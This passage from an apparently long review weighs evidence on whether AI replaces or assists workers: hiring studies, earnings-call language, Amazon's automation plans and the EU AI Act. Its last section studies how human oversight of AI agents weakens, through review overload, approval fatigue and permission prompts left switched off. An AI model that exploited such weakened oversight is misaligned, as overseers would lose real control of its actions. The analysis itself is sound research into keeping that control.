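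Stevens estimates that the firms most dependent on freelancers spent three cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. For firms somewhat less dependent on freelancers, the figure was 30 cents. He interprets the three-cent figure as a large cost saving. But the AI may not have done the same work as the freelancers. A firm could have dropped a project, given it to its employees, or used AI from Google or Microsoft, which the study doesn't count.

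The choice of firms causes another problem. The firms most dependent on freelancers spent at least 75% of their money on them in one quarter of 2022. Such a firm is probably in the middle of an unusual project, and its freelance spending would fall afterwards even without AI. Stevens also notes that these firms' freelance spending was already unusually high in late 2021. AI's share of spending also rose more than five times as much as the freelancers' share fell, so most of the money for AI came from elsewhere. The study is evidence that AI replaced some freelancers, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of what replacing them costs.

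The evidence on junior employees comes from a more careful study. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) also uses Revelio's career profiles, but identifies adopters by their job advertisements. In the May 2026 revision, a firm counts as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had done so.

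Junior employment at these firms began to fall relative to other firms at the start of 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment continued to grow faster at adopting firms than elsewhere, as it had since 2015. The junior decline came mainly from slower hiring. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave relative to juniors elsewhere, so their jobs would have looked safer judged by departures alone.

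Kharazian and colleagues found the opposite for entry-level staff, using career data from the same company. The results may differ because the two studies covered different firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were 3.7% of firms but had about 16% of employment, so they were roughly five times as large as the others on average. The gains in the Ramp study were concentrated in the information sector. Baslandze and colleagues also found that large firms expected AI to reduce their workforce, while small ones did not. But neither of the two conflicting studies is an experiment, and firm size may not fully explain the difference.

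The decline in junior employment also began soon after ChatGPT appeared, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some employers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over. They can't test this directly, but several patterns fit it, including a rise in mentions of AI on companies' calls with investors. A later section examines whether such language predicts employment. If they are right, developers' forecasts could affect jobs before their products do, because an employer who believes AI will soon replace junior analysts has a reason not to train any. Hiring might recover if the forecasts prove too optimistic.

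A falling share of junior hires is weaker evidence that AI is replacing junior workers than a falling number. Wilmers and colleagues report that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell. By August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. If a company raised its technical hiring from 100 people to 200 while the junior share fell from 30% to 20%, it would hire 40 juniors instead of 30.

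### Jobs that employers never advertise

Anthropic has also interviewed its customers about their workforces. *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which shares its title with Microsoft's study of Copilot, covers 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the results can't be generalised to the whole economy.

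Two thirds of the companies in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions were at companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company used an agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%.

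Nine companies had also cut outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (发现明日产品的, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews. Many of the contractors were abroad, and Faisal says the researchers see this as a possible early warning for countries that sell business services to American companies.

In each row of the table, a company with 100 employees ends up needing 20 fewer people than it would without AI. A count of layoffs would miss most of these reductions.

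| What the company does | Layoffs | Change in its own headcount | Fewer people at work because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 20 employees | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| Does not replace 20 employees who resign | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Cancels a plan to hire 20 people | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ends a contract that kept 20 outside workers busy | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Headcount figures show only the first two cases. In the third, the losers are people who would have applied for jobs that are never advertised, and they can't know that AI is the reason. In the fourth, the job losses may appear in another company's accounts or another country's statistics. In any of the last three cases, a developer could truthfully say that no employee of its customer had lost a job.

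This may partly explain why two thirds of Anthropic's interviewees reported an effect on hiring, while only 2% of firms in the Census survey reported a decrease in employment. A manager who hired 10 people instead of 13 might well tell the Census Bureau that AI had not reduced employment, but mention the three people not hired in a long interview. Anthropic's customers are also likely to use AI more heavily than the average firm that has adopted it.

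Cancelled plans are poor evidence in one respect, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without AI. One startup told the interviewers it would need four times as many employees without AI. But it might not have been able to pay them, in which case AI made a small company possible rather than replacing three quarters of a workforce. The reviewers are stronger evidence of replacement, because that company had planned to hire them.

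The interviews also help show what "augmentation" means to an employer. Of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% reduced costs and 7% directly benefited employees, according to the Chinese summary. An executive at one company discovered that employees were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. Saving a worker ten hours a week is augmentation by almost any definition, but an employer that learns about those hours can fill them with work it would otherwise have hired someone to do.

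Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and the people it interviewed may have been reluctant to describe dismissals to a supplier. However, a company that wanted only reassuring findings would probably not have published the figure on hiring.

### Call centres

Customer service is a good place to look for substitution, since so many AI agents are built for it. Heavy adopters in the Ramp study expanded their own customer-service staff, while some companies that Anthropic interviewed cut outsourced customer-service work. Both can happen at once, because a fast-growing software company may need more staff to serve its customers while older companies send less work to outside call centres.

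Figures for a single country can mislead, because call-centre work moves between countries. Suppose 40 of every 100 call-centre workers in the world are in rich countries. If rich countries lose 10 of those jobs and poorer countries gain 5, the world total falls by 5% even though employment in poorer countries grows.

An employer under pressure to cut costs can install an AI agent, move the work to a cheaper country, or do both. AI may even help the cheaper country for a while, if it lets less experienced staff there handle difficult calls. But the cuts to foreign contractors that Anthropic's customers described would eventually reduce employment there.

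Products that help call-centre staff can also reduce the number of jobs. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others in which an AI assistant raised by 14% the rate at which customer-service agents at one firm resolved problems, without job losses at the time. If call centres everywhere achieved the same gain, passed the whole saving on in lower prices and faced a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, they would need about 6% fewer people (1.14^(−0.5) ≈ 0.94), even if no chatbot answered calls on its own.

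## Whether companies' own words predict their employment

On quarterly earnings calls with investors, many executives of listed companies explain what new technology means for their staff. The transcripts go back two decades, so researchers can compare what executives said with employment at their companies. Most of these executives run companies that use technology rather than develop AI, so the transcripts are better evidence of employers' framing (how they describe technology's relation to their workers) than of developers' stated goals.

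### Twenty years of earnings calls

*Technological change and labor outcomes*, by Aromí, Bonel and Llada, is the closest test of framing. They collected 253,602 transcripts from 7,449 companies whose shares traded in the United States between 2005 and 2024. A program extracted sentences containing terms such as "robots" or "algorithm", along with the sentences on either side, which gave 210,728 excerpts. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then judged whether each excerpt concerned workers and, if so, scored it from 0 (technology replaces labour) to 10 (technology makes workers more capable).

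A 2007 remark by the robot maker iRobot, about a robot that lets police officers subdue suspects from a distance, scored 10. A 2024 remark by the healthcare company Nutex Health, about automating its billing and collections, scored 0. For each industry, the researchers counted the excerpts that scored exactly 10 and those that scored exactly 0, per thousand words of transcript, instead of averaging the scores. Even the industry with the most augmentation talk had only about one excerpt scoring 10 in every 11,000 words.

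They compared these counts with employment and pay growth in 545 occupations across 151 industries. The table's last column compares the 10% of industries with the most talk of augmentation to the rest.

| Growth, 2005–2024 | Coefficient for augmentation talk | Coefficient for automation talk | Extra growth in the top tenth for augmentation talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 3.24 | 0.56 (could be zero) | 10 points (weak evidence) |
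| Pay | 7.92 | −0.45 (could be zero) | 31 points |
| Wage bill | 10.55 | 0.30 (could be zero) | 41 points |

The employment gains went to managers and professionals, whose numbers grew 32 points more in the top tenth of industries. Other occupations in those industries gained pay but not jobs. On a first reading, talk of augmentation seems good for workers, and talk of automation doesn't seem to harm them.

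The study doesn't support that advice, because the talk and the outcomes cover the same years. Remarks from 2023, among others, are used to predict growth that began in 2005, and years of hiring may lead executives to talk about what their employees can do. The researchers used employment figures only from the start and end of the period. With figures for a year in between, such as 2010, they could check whether talk before that year was correlated with growth after it.

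The industries also differ in ways that have little to do with framing. Three of the five industries with the most augmentation talk, including software publishers, belong to the information sector. Aromí and colleagues compare industries within the same broad sector, but the information sector also contains newspaper publishers, which software companies would have outgrown whatever their executives had said. Since the top tenth contains only about 15 industries, a few fast-growing ones could account for the whole gap.

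The lack of a link between automation talk and jobs is even harder to interpret because the companies talking include both makers and buyers of technology. Makers of metalworking machinery talk about automation more than any other industry. When one of them tells investors that its machines replace workers, it presumably means its customers' workers. But the study compares the remark with employment at the machinery makers, who may hire more people if the machines sell well. Autor and colleagues avoided this problem by matching patents to the workers whose tasks they resembled, and they did find that automation was associated with falling employment.

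Errors by the language model may also have hidden a link. To check its work, the researchers read 500 excerpts. The model had flagged 292 of them as being about labour, but 141 of those (48%) were not. At that rate, about 48,000 of the 99,349 excerpts behind the results are not about labour. The model's scores from 0 to 10 were better, with a correlation of 0.73 with the researchers' own scores.

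In most industries, executives talked about automation more than augmentation, up to four times as much in manufacturing and transport, whereas almost all the startups in the 2018 survey claimed to enhance people. This contrast doesn't depend on the employment figures. Investors want to hear about savings, so companies may describe the same technology more as a replacement for labour on an earnings call than on a product page.

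### Talk of AI at individual firms

Rice and Guerrini (2026), two central bank economists, avoided the problems of industry averages by following individual companies. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, they analysed calls by 13,331 listed firms around the world from 2010 to 2025. They used a language model to separate statements that a firm was deploying AI from general comments such as "AI is top of mind for everyone today". They counted a firm as an adopter once it had reported deploying AI in two consecutive quarters. They did not record whether executives presented AI as helping workers or replacing them.

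Adopters were already larger and faster-growing than other firms, and a simple comparison in the March 2026 draft showed no effect on employment. The researchers then paired 1,296 adopters with firms in the same sector that had similar size, growth and profits but never reported deploying AI. After adoption, adopters' employment grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than that of the matched firms. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have about 30 fewer after three years than it would have had otherwise.

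Rice and Guerrini think that AI began to replace labour after ChatGPT appeared. They estimate that adoption slowed annual employment growth by 0.7 percentage points from late 2022, compared with 0.3 points (possibly zero) before. But the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error, so the data don't establish that anything changed. Interest rates also rose and the technology sector slumped in the later period, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate these effects from those of AI. Some firms may also have mentioned AI while carrying out restructuring they had planned anyway.

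The March draft comes closer to testing whether a firm's stated purpose for AI predicts its employment. It separates firms that described using AI internally, such as for back-office work, from those that described putting it into products for customers. The estimated slowdown was slightly smaller for internal use (0.9 points a year) than for products (1.3 points), though internal use might be expected to cause bigger job losses. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the stated purpose would not have helped predict which adopters would slow their hiring.

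A company's talk about AI may not even reflect what it is doing. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, studied 721 American companies outside the technology industry from 2016 to 2024, comparing executives' prepared remarks about their current in-house AI work with the share of employees whose online career profiles described AI jobs. Companies that talked more about AI did not employ more AI staff, even two years later. Executives whose wealth depended heavily on the share price were more likely to talk more about AI without hiring more AI staff. More talk was associated with a higher share price in the days around those remarks, but only AI staffing was associated with better returns in the longer run.

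Li's result is a reason for caution about Rice and Guerrini's measure but does not refute it, because the measure also counts companies that buy AI tools and need no specialists to run them. Both studies leave open the possibility that executives who are about to cut costs talk about AI because it makes the cuts sound like progress. The talk would then predict slower hiring even if the AI did nothing.

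### Optimism, productivity and layoffs

Mark Ma, who teaches business at the University of Pittsburgh, described related research in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). He and his colleagues analysed millions of Glassdoor employee reviews, thousands of financial reports, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. Their tracker covers more than 3,200 firms and also draws on earnings calls, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

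Managers' optimism about AI was not clearly related to their firm's productivity, but employees' feelings about AI were. Ma concludes that fear of losing their jobs makes employees less productive with AI, which cancels out much of the expected gain. This is plausible, but employees at a firm that is already doing badly also have good reason to be gloomy about AI, which would produce the same association. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders promised more than they delivered, compared with 7.2% where delivery came first.

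Ma and colleagues also found that announcements of AI investment and of layoffs caused by AI became more frequent together, which they interpret as a deliberate strategy. But both became common after ChatGPT, so they would have risen together even if they were unconnected. A better argument is that some companies laid people off before investing, to free up money for AI. Those employees lost their jobs because of AI's cost rather than its abilities, so even an honest description of the product would not have warned them.

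Optimism is a poor predictor partly because nearly every executive expresses it. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 earnings calls. Of the sentences in which executives mentioned AI and productivity together, 95% described productivity as rising and about 95% concerned the future. Executives give figures much less often. Goldman Sachs found that 70% of management teams in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, discussed AI on their calls, but only 10% quantified its effect for a particular use and 1% quantified its effect on earnings, according to Fortune (2026).

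Positive talk about AI does seem to go with increased spending. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, found that growth in capital and research spending at public firms came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. This is evidence that these companies meant what they said about investing, but it doesn't show how many people they will employ.

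Companies may also change their wording because they know software will score it. Cao, Jiang and colleagues found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* that firms whose filings attract many automated downloads avoid words that algorithms treat as negative. If investors or unions started scoring earnings calls for automation and augmentation, executives could learn to say "augment" more often without changing their plans.

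### Promises and later staffing

When Salesforce launched Agentforce, it promised that the agents would help employees and also that they could work without human intervention. Its support staff then shrank by about 44%, so the claim that the agents could work alone predicted support jobs better than the promise to help employees did. That promise was a better predictor of employment across the whole company, if Salesforce is right that it moved many of the affected support staff to other work and expanded other departments.

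By contrast, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. Klarna's own workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024, but the decline had begun before the assistant was launched. Many of its service agents worked for contractors and so were not in these figures. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered the quality of its service, and that it was recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna's claim of replacement was right about the direction of the change but overstated how complete and permanent it was.

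IKEA's reassurance about jobs held, at least for a time. Its largest operator, Ingka, introduced a chatbot called Billie in 2021. Two years later, Ingka told Reuters that Billie had dealt with 47% of customers' queries to its call centres, that the company had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers, and that it did not expect AI to reduce its headcount. Billie automated queries much as Salesforce's agents did, but Ingka had other work it wanted the same people to do. These are the company's own figures, though, and they don't show how many of the 8,500 still work there.

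Anthropic develops AI and employs people who use it heavily, so its staffing is a small test of Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs. Juniors make up a falling share of its technical hires, which fits the warning, although the number of juniors may not have fallen. But Amodei was predicting job losses across the economy, which staffing at one AI company can't confirm.

Promises are more reliable when someone can enforce them. *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation* (Fox and Shorey, 2025) describes contracts, negotiated by the Transport Workers Union in the United States, that forbid employers from laying off bus operators and mechanics or cutting their pay because of new technology. Unlike these contracts, which bind the employer, a developer's promise about its customers' staff binds nobody. But even a contract that forbids layoffs doesn't oblige the employer to hire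 replacements for workers who retire.

### When replacement is called help

Fox and Shorey use the term "augmentation-washing" for language of empowerment and collaboration that hides what a technology does to workers. Their main example is Amazon. They compare the practice with greenwashing, in which a company uses friendly branding to hide environmental harm.

In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents about robots. Fortune (2025) summarises a plan to automate 75% of operations and avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, which would save about 30 cents per item. heise online's *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots* reports that avoided hires would exceed 600,000 by 2033, although Amazon hoped to sell twice as many products by then.

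Amazon's chief roboticist, Tye Brady, had said earlier that year that the robots would replace long-standing tasks and not long-serving workers. He could prove right even if the whole plan succeeds. Amazon has almost 1.2 million employees in the United States. If that number stayed the same and robots let the company avoid 600,000 hires, they would have reduced its demand for labour by a third, from about 1.8 million people, without anyone being dismissed.

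The documents are unusually good evidence about framing because they show the company choosing its words. People Matters reports that they discuss saying "advanced technology" instead of "automation" and "AI", and "cobot" (collaborative robot) instead of "robot". The word "cobot" once had a precise meaning. Fox and Shorey trace it to engineers at Northwestern University in the 1990s, who built devices that mechanically assisted assembly workers while the workers controlled the movement. In 2000 The Wall Street Journal defined a cobot as a robot designed to help workers "instead of replacing them". Once companies use the word for machines that reduce hiring, it no longer distinguishes machines that help workers from machines that replace them.

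Amazon's patents were more informative, since the company was already one of the leading owners of robot patents that promised to save labour.

The plan's results are not yet known, and Amazon played down the report. Nobody can count avoided hires directly, but staffing can be compared across warehouses. According to Outlook Business, Amazon says robots reduced the workforce at its site in Shreveport, Louisiana, by about 25% compared with sites without such automation, and it wants to copy the design at about 40 others. If staffing per parcel falls by a similar amount at those sites, the documents will have been a better forecast than Brady's remark.

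Fox and Shorey also object to what happens to the workers who remain. In their account, these workers often end up watching the machines, clearing jams and doing whatever the robots can't, so that the person assists the machine. Headcount figures would not show this. Their charge that talk of augmentation is a deliberate disguise is harder to prove in general. The Amazon documents support it in one case, but many managers may use "augment" loosely and sincerely, as Afshar did at Salesforce, for any change that removes dull work. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the company was planning when it spoke.

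### When AI gets the blame for other cuts

Employers can also overstate AI's role in job losses. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted about 55,000 American layoffs in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, or 4.5% of the total, according to Fortune (2026). CXM's *What the Gallup AI Layoff Gap Means for the Employees Who Stay* reports that AI made up almost 40% of employers' stated reasons in a more recent month. But when Gallup polled laid-off workers about the main reason, only 1% named AI or automation. Most named restructuring, budget cuts or the economy.

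These figures conflict less than they seem. A few large announcements can dominate the reasons employers give in a single month. The payments company Block, for instance, cut more than 4,000 jobs at once, about 40% of its workforce, and attributed the cuts to AI. Employees also rarely see how managers reached a decision, and an employer that replaces people with AI may well call it a restructuring. The true share is probably between 1% and 40%, a range too wide to be very useful.

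Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* suggests that some mention AI to look efficient to investors, and others to frighten the remaining staff into using it. Mentioning AI doesn't reliably impress investors. Ma and colleagues found that share prices hardly moved on average after companies announced layoffs they linked to AI, although Block's rose.

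Some employers may cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do later. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% of respondents in 2026 reported that it had. If the two groups were comparable, at most 44% of those who predicted cuts were right (14/32). Employers who cut jobs too early may regret it. Built In's *Will Companies Pay Later for Today’s AI-Driven Layoffs?* argues that experienced staff are often among those laid off, and that hiring such people back costs more than keeping them.

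Companies may already be blaming AI for layoffs less often. Hernandez-Arthur (2026), in *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs*, reports that chief executives who used to boast about how many workers AI could replace have become more careful as economic worries have grown. The number of layoffs attributed to AI could therefore fall even if AI replaces more people than before.

The two distortions have opposite effects on how well companies' words appear to predict employment. Suppose falling sales lead 100 companies to cut 100 jobs each, and half of the companies blame AI. A count of stated reasons would attribute 5,000 job losses to AI, and talk of replacement would appear to predict job losses very well. A comparison with similar companies that had the same fall in sales but no AI would show that AI had caused none of the losses. Companies that engage in augmentation-washing describe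 real replacement as help for workers, so promises of help predict less than they would if every company described its plans honestly.

### The missing study

Nobody has linked developers' promises about many products to later employment at the companies that bought them. Such a study would be expensive but feasible. Researchers could start with customer service, where many developers sell products for the same jobs. They would collect launch announcements and archived product pages for perhaps 150 products, including ones that failed. Two people who had not seen any employment figures would label each product by whether its developer promised to help workers, replace them or both, using the same type of document for every developer. They would separately record what the product could do without a person and how the developer charged for it.

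The researchers would also have to know who bought each product and when. Spending records like Ramp's show which suppliers a company pays, and payroll records show how many people it employs in each occupation. The outcomes should include pay, vacancies and spending on contractors, since headcount alone would miss cancelled hiring and outsourced work. With these data, the researchers could estimate an equation such as:

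change in support jobs = *a* + *b* × (sold as replacement) + *c* × (works without a person) + *d* × (customer's earlier growth) + error

The coefficient *b* is the difference in job growth between customers of products that can do the same amount of work on their own but come with different promises. If *b* were close to zero and *c* strongly negative, the developer's promise would add nothing to a plain description of the product. Many workers know only the promise, so the researchers should also estimate the equation without the *c* term. To test whether the equation can forecast job growth, they would fit it to earlier products, use it to predict job growth at customers of later ones, and check whether its predictions were more accurate than predictions that ignored the promise.

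Companies that already intend to cut staff may prefer products sold as replacements. This would not make the forecast less accurate, but *b* would not measure an effect of the promise. To test whether the wording itself has an effect, a developer could describe the same product truthfully in two ways, as saving labour or as helping staff, and randomly choose which description each potential customer sees.

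A handful of famous companies is too small a sample to settle the question, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose support jobs grow by 3 percentage points less at customers of products sold as replacement than at customers of products sold as help, and that growth typically varies by 20 points from one company to another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about 700 customers in each group. They would need more if they included several customers of each product, because customers of the same product tend to have similar results. If a twentieth of the variation is between products and each product has 20 customers in the study, each group would need about 1,400 customers, or roughly 70 products.

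Finding 70 products that developers openly sell as replacements for workers might be the hardest part of the study, since so many developers promise to help workers instead. The researchers would also be wise to save copies of the product pages before announcing the study, in case developers rewrite them.

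## Whether people keep real control when AI is sold as an assistant

A developer that promises augmentation usually implies that people will keep their jobs and stay in charge of the work. An employer can deliver one without the other, by keeping its whole staff but leaving them nothing to decide, or by dismissing half of them and letting the rest overrule the AI.

The table imagines a support centre that had 100 representatives before it bought an AI agent to write replies and propose refunds.

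| | Staff can change or stop what the AI does | Staff only approve what the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a job | 100 representatives rewrite the drafts as they see fit and decide every refund | 100 representatives each click "approve" hundreds of times a day and have to justify any refusal to a manager |
| Fewer people have jobs | 40 representatives handle the disputes, can reverse the agent's refunds and can switch it off | 10 representatives sign off batches of cases that they have no time to open |

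Headcount shows a company's row in the table but not its column. Workers whose union won a ban on layoffs could still end up in the top right cell. The Human Agency Scale doesn't separate the columns either, because it describes how much human involvement a task needs, which may be more than an employer allows. A vendor could truthfully claim that its product keeps "a human in the loop" in all four cells.

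### What a person needs in order to overrule a machine

Human oversight is meaningful if a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change or stop what an AI system does. Incentives matter too, because someone who has all of these may still approve everything if the employer rewards only speed.

The best-known legal version of this idea is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 adds duties for the organisations that use these systems. The table compares both articles, as adopted in 2024, with the five conditions.

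| Condition | How it can fail at the support centre | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The representative sees the proposed refund but not the customer's history | The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output |
| Time | A new case appears every 30 seconds | No minimum, although employers must give overseers the "necessary support" |
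| Competence | New staff have never settled a complaint themselves | Employers must choose people with the necessary competence and training |
| Authority | Only a manager can reject the agent's decision | The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system |
| Incentives | The bonus depends on the number of cases closed | Nothing directly, although the design must help overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines |

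The law is weakest on time and incentives, which are also the conditions an employer under pressure to save money is most likely to neglect.

The oversight rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary of the original proposal, lists human oversight among the requirements it would delay. The final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the new date at 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A recruitment system that an employer buys before December 2027 stays outside the rules until someone significantly changes its design. Suppliers and users of existing systems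 meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

Most AI assistants will never fall under Article 14, because chatbots that answer billing questions and tools that write software are not normally high-risk. The article is also meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not cover how interesting or independent the overseer's job should be. An office worker may therefore benefit from it more when applying for a job than when using an assistant at work.

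### How control shrinks as output grows

Suppose a reviewer has 400 minutes a day to check 40 items, or ten minutes each. If AI doubles the output to 80 items and nobody adds reviewers, the reviewer has five minutes for each, with the same job, title and legal authority as before.

If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can now properly check only half of the items. When 5% of items contain mistakes, the reviewer used to face two mistakes a day and could find both. Now there are four, and a reviewer who checks 40 items at random will find two on average and miss two. Even if the AI makes half as many mistakes per item as people did, the reviewer will miss one a day on average, having previously been able to find them all. The reviewer could do better by checking the riskiest items, if someone can tell in advance which those are.

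*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The company reached the target in the tenth month, as the average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 changes a month per active developer. At most software companies, a colleague reads each change before it becomes part of the product.

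The company also had more active developers by then, so total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of code reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

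These percentages understate how much code went unread. For every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, it later made about 310 in the same length of time. The number with no human review rose from 11 to roughly 99, a ninefold increase. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month in both periods and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. This is what one would expect if each person has a roughly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

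The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the lost review didn't matter, because He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects, failures in service and code that will be hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a problem before reversing a change, and fewer people were reading the code. But much of the old human review may have been a formality, and the automated reviewers may have caught some mistakes people would have missed.

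Control weakened because there was much more to review. He et al. found no sign that reviewers were less careful with AI's work than with their colleagues'. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review at 224 organisations that publish AI software. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-made changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a small number of very productive contributors must account for it. The review rate fell below 30% among contributors the study calls "fleet operators",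 a term that suggests one person directing many agents. That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so some of these contributors already worked with little review.

Nearly all reviewers use AI as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand changes or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI's comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. The results don't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume, because developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty with the amount they had to review. However, they may have turned to AI because they already had too much to read.

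### Approving, interrupting and planning

Users of a coding agent can also choose how closely to supervise it. Business customers already delegate most of what they send to Claude through its API, but Anthropic can't tell from the API logs who checks the results. It knows more about Claude Code because it can follow whole sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions.

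The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that these users still oversee Claude, but in a different way, and that being able to step in when it matters is enough. A good manager treats a trusted employee this way, but the figures support the conclusion less well than they seem to, because a turn without approvals can be much longer. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, they interrupt less often per minute than new users do.

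Supervision also falls as the work gets harder. Through the API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step is impractical when there are hundreds, yet complex tasks are presumably where an unnoticed mistake does the most harm.

Having to approve an AI agent's actions may give users little real control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission and start a quarter of sessions with the requests switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic gave paid testers a series of requests that included a dangerous one, the testers rejected it about 17% of the time if it came early and about 5% of the time if it came after 50 or more others.

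Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had a reason to present human approval as weak. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, the same problem the reviewer with 80 items faces.

When Claude presents a plan before it starts, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, also finds that people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who rejects two plans in five has more real control than someone who approves 97 steps in 100, even though the second person is asked to approve something far more often. But control over the plan is not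 enough if the danger lies in a single step, such as deleting the wrong file.

### Whether people and AI do better together

People and AI together often do no better than one of them alone, which makes it harder to justify keeping people in control. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse when the task was to make a decision and better when it was to create something. They also tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI alone outperformed people.

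The difference between the two comparisons matters a great deal for promises of augmentation. The table shows the percentage of cases that two hypothetical products get right.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| Product B | 70% | 75% | 88% |

The developer of Product A can truthfully advertise that it makes workers 15 points more accurate. An employer can see from the same row that removing the worker would add another 5 points and save a salary. Product B is the better assistant, but it would score lower than Product A in an ordinary test of AI working alone.

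In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that hospitals should usually assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

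These studies used older and weaker AI, but Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky reached much the same conclusion in a 2025 experiment on fact-checking. People made less effort when the AI appeared confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's prediction helped very little.

The 2026 data on Claude Code are more encouraging, because sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject. Human knowledge therefore still seemed to contribute something. But Anthropic did not compare these sessions with Claude working alone on the same tasks, and experts may choose better tasks to delegate.

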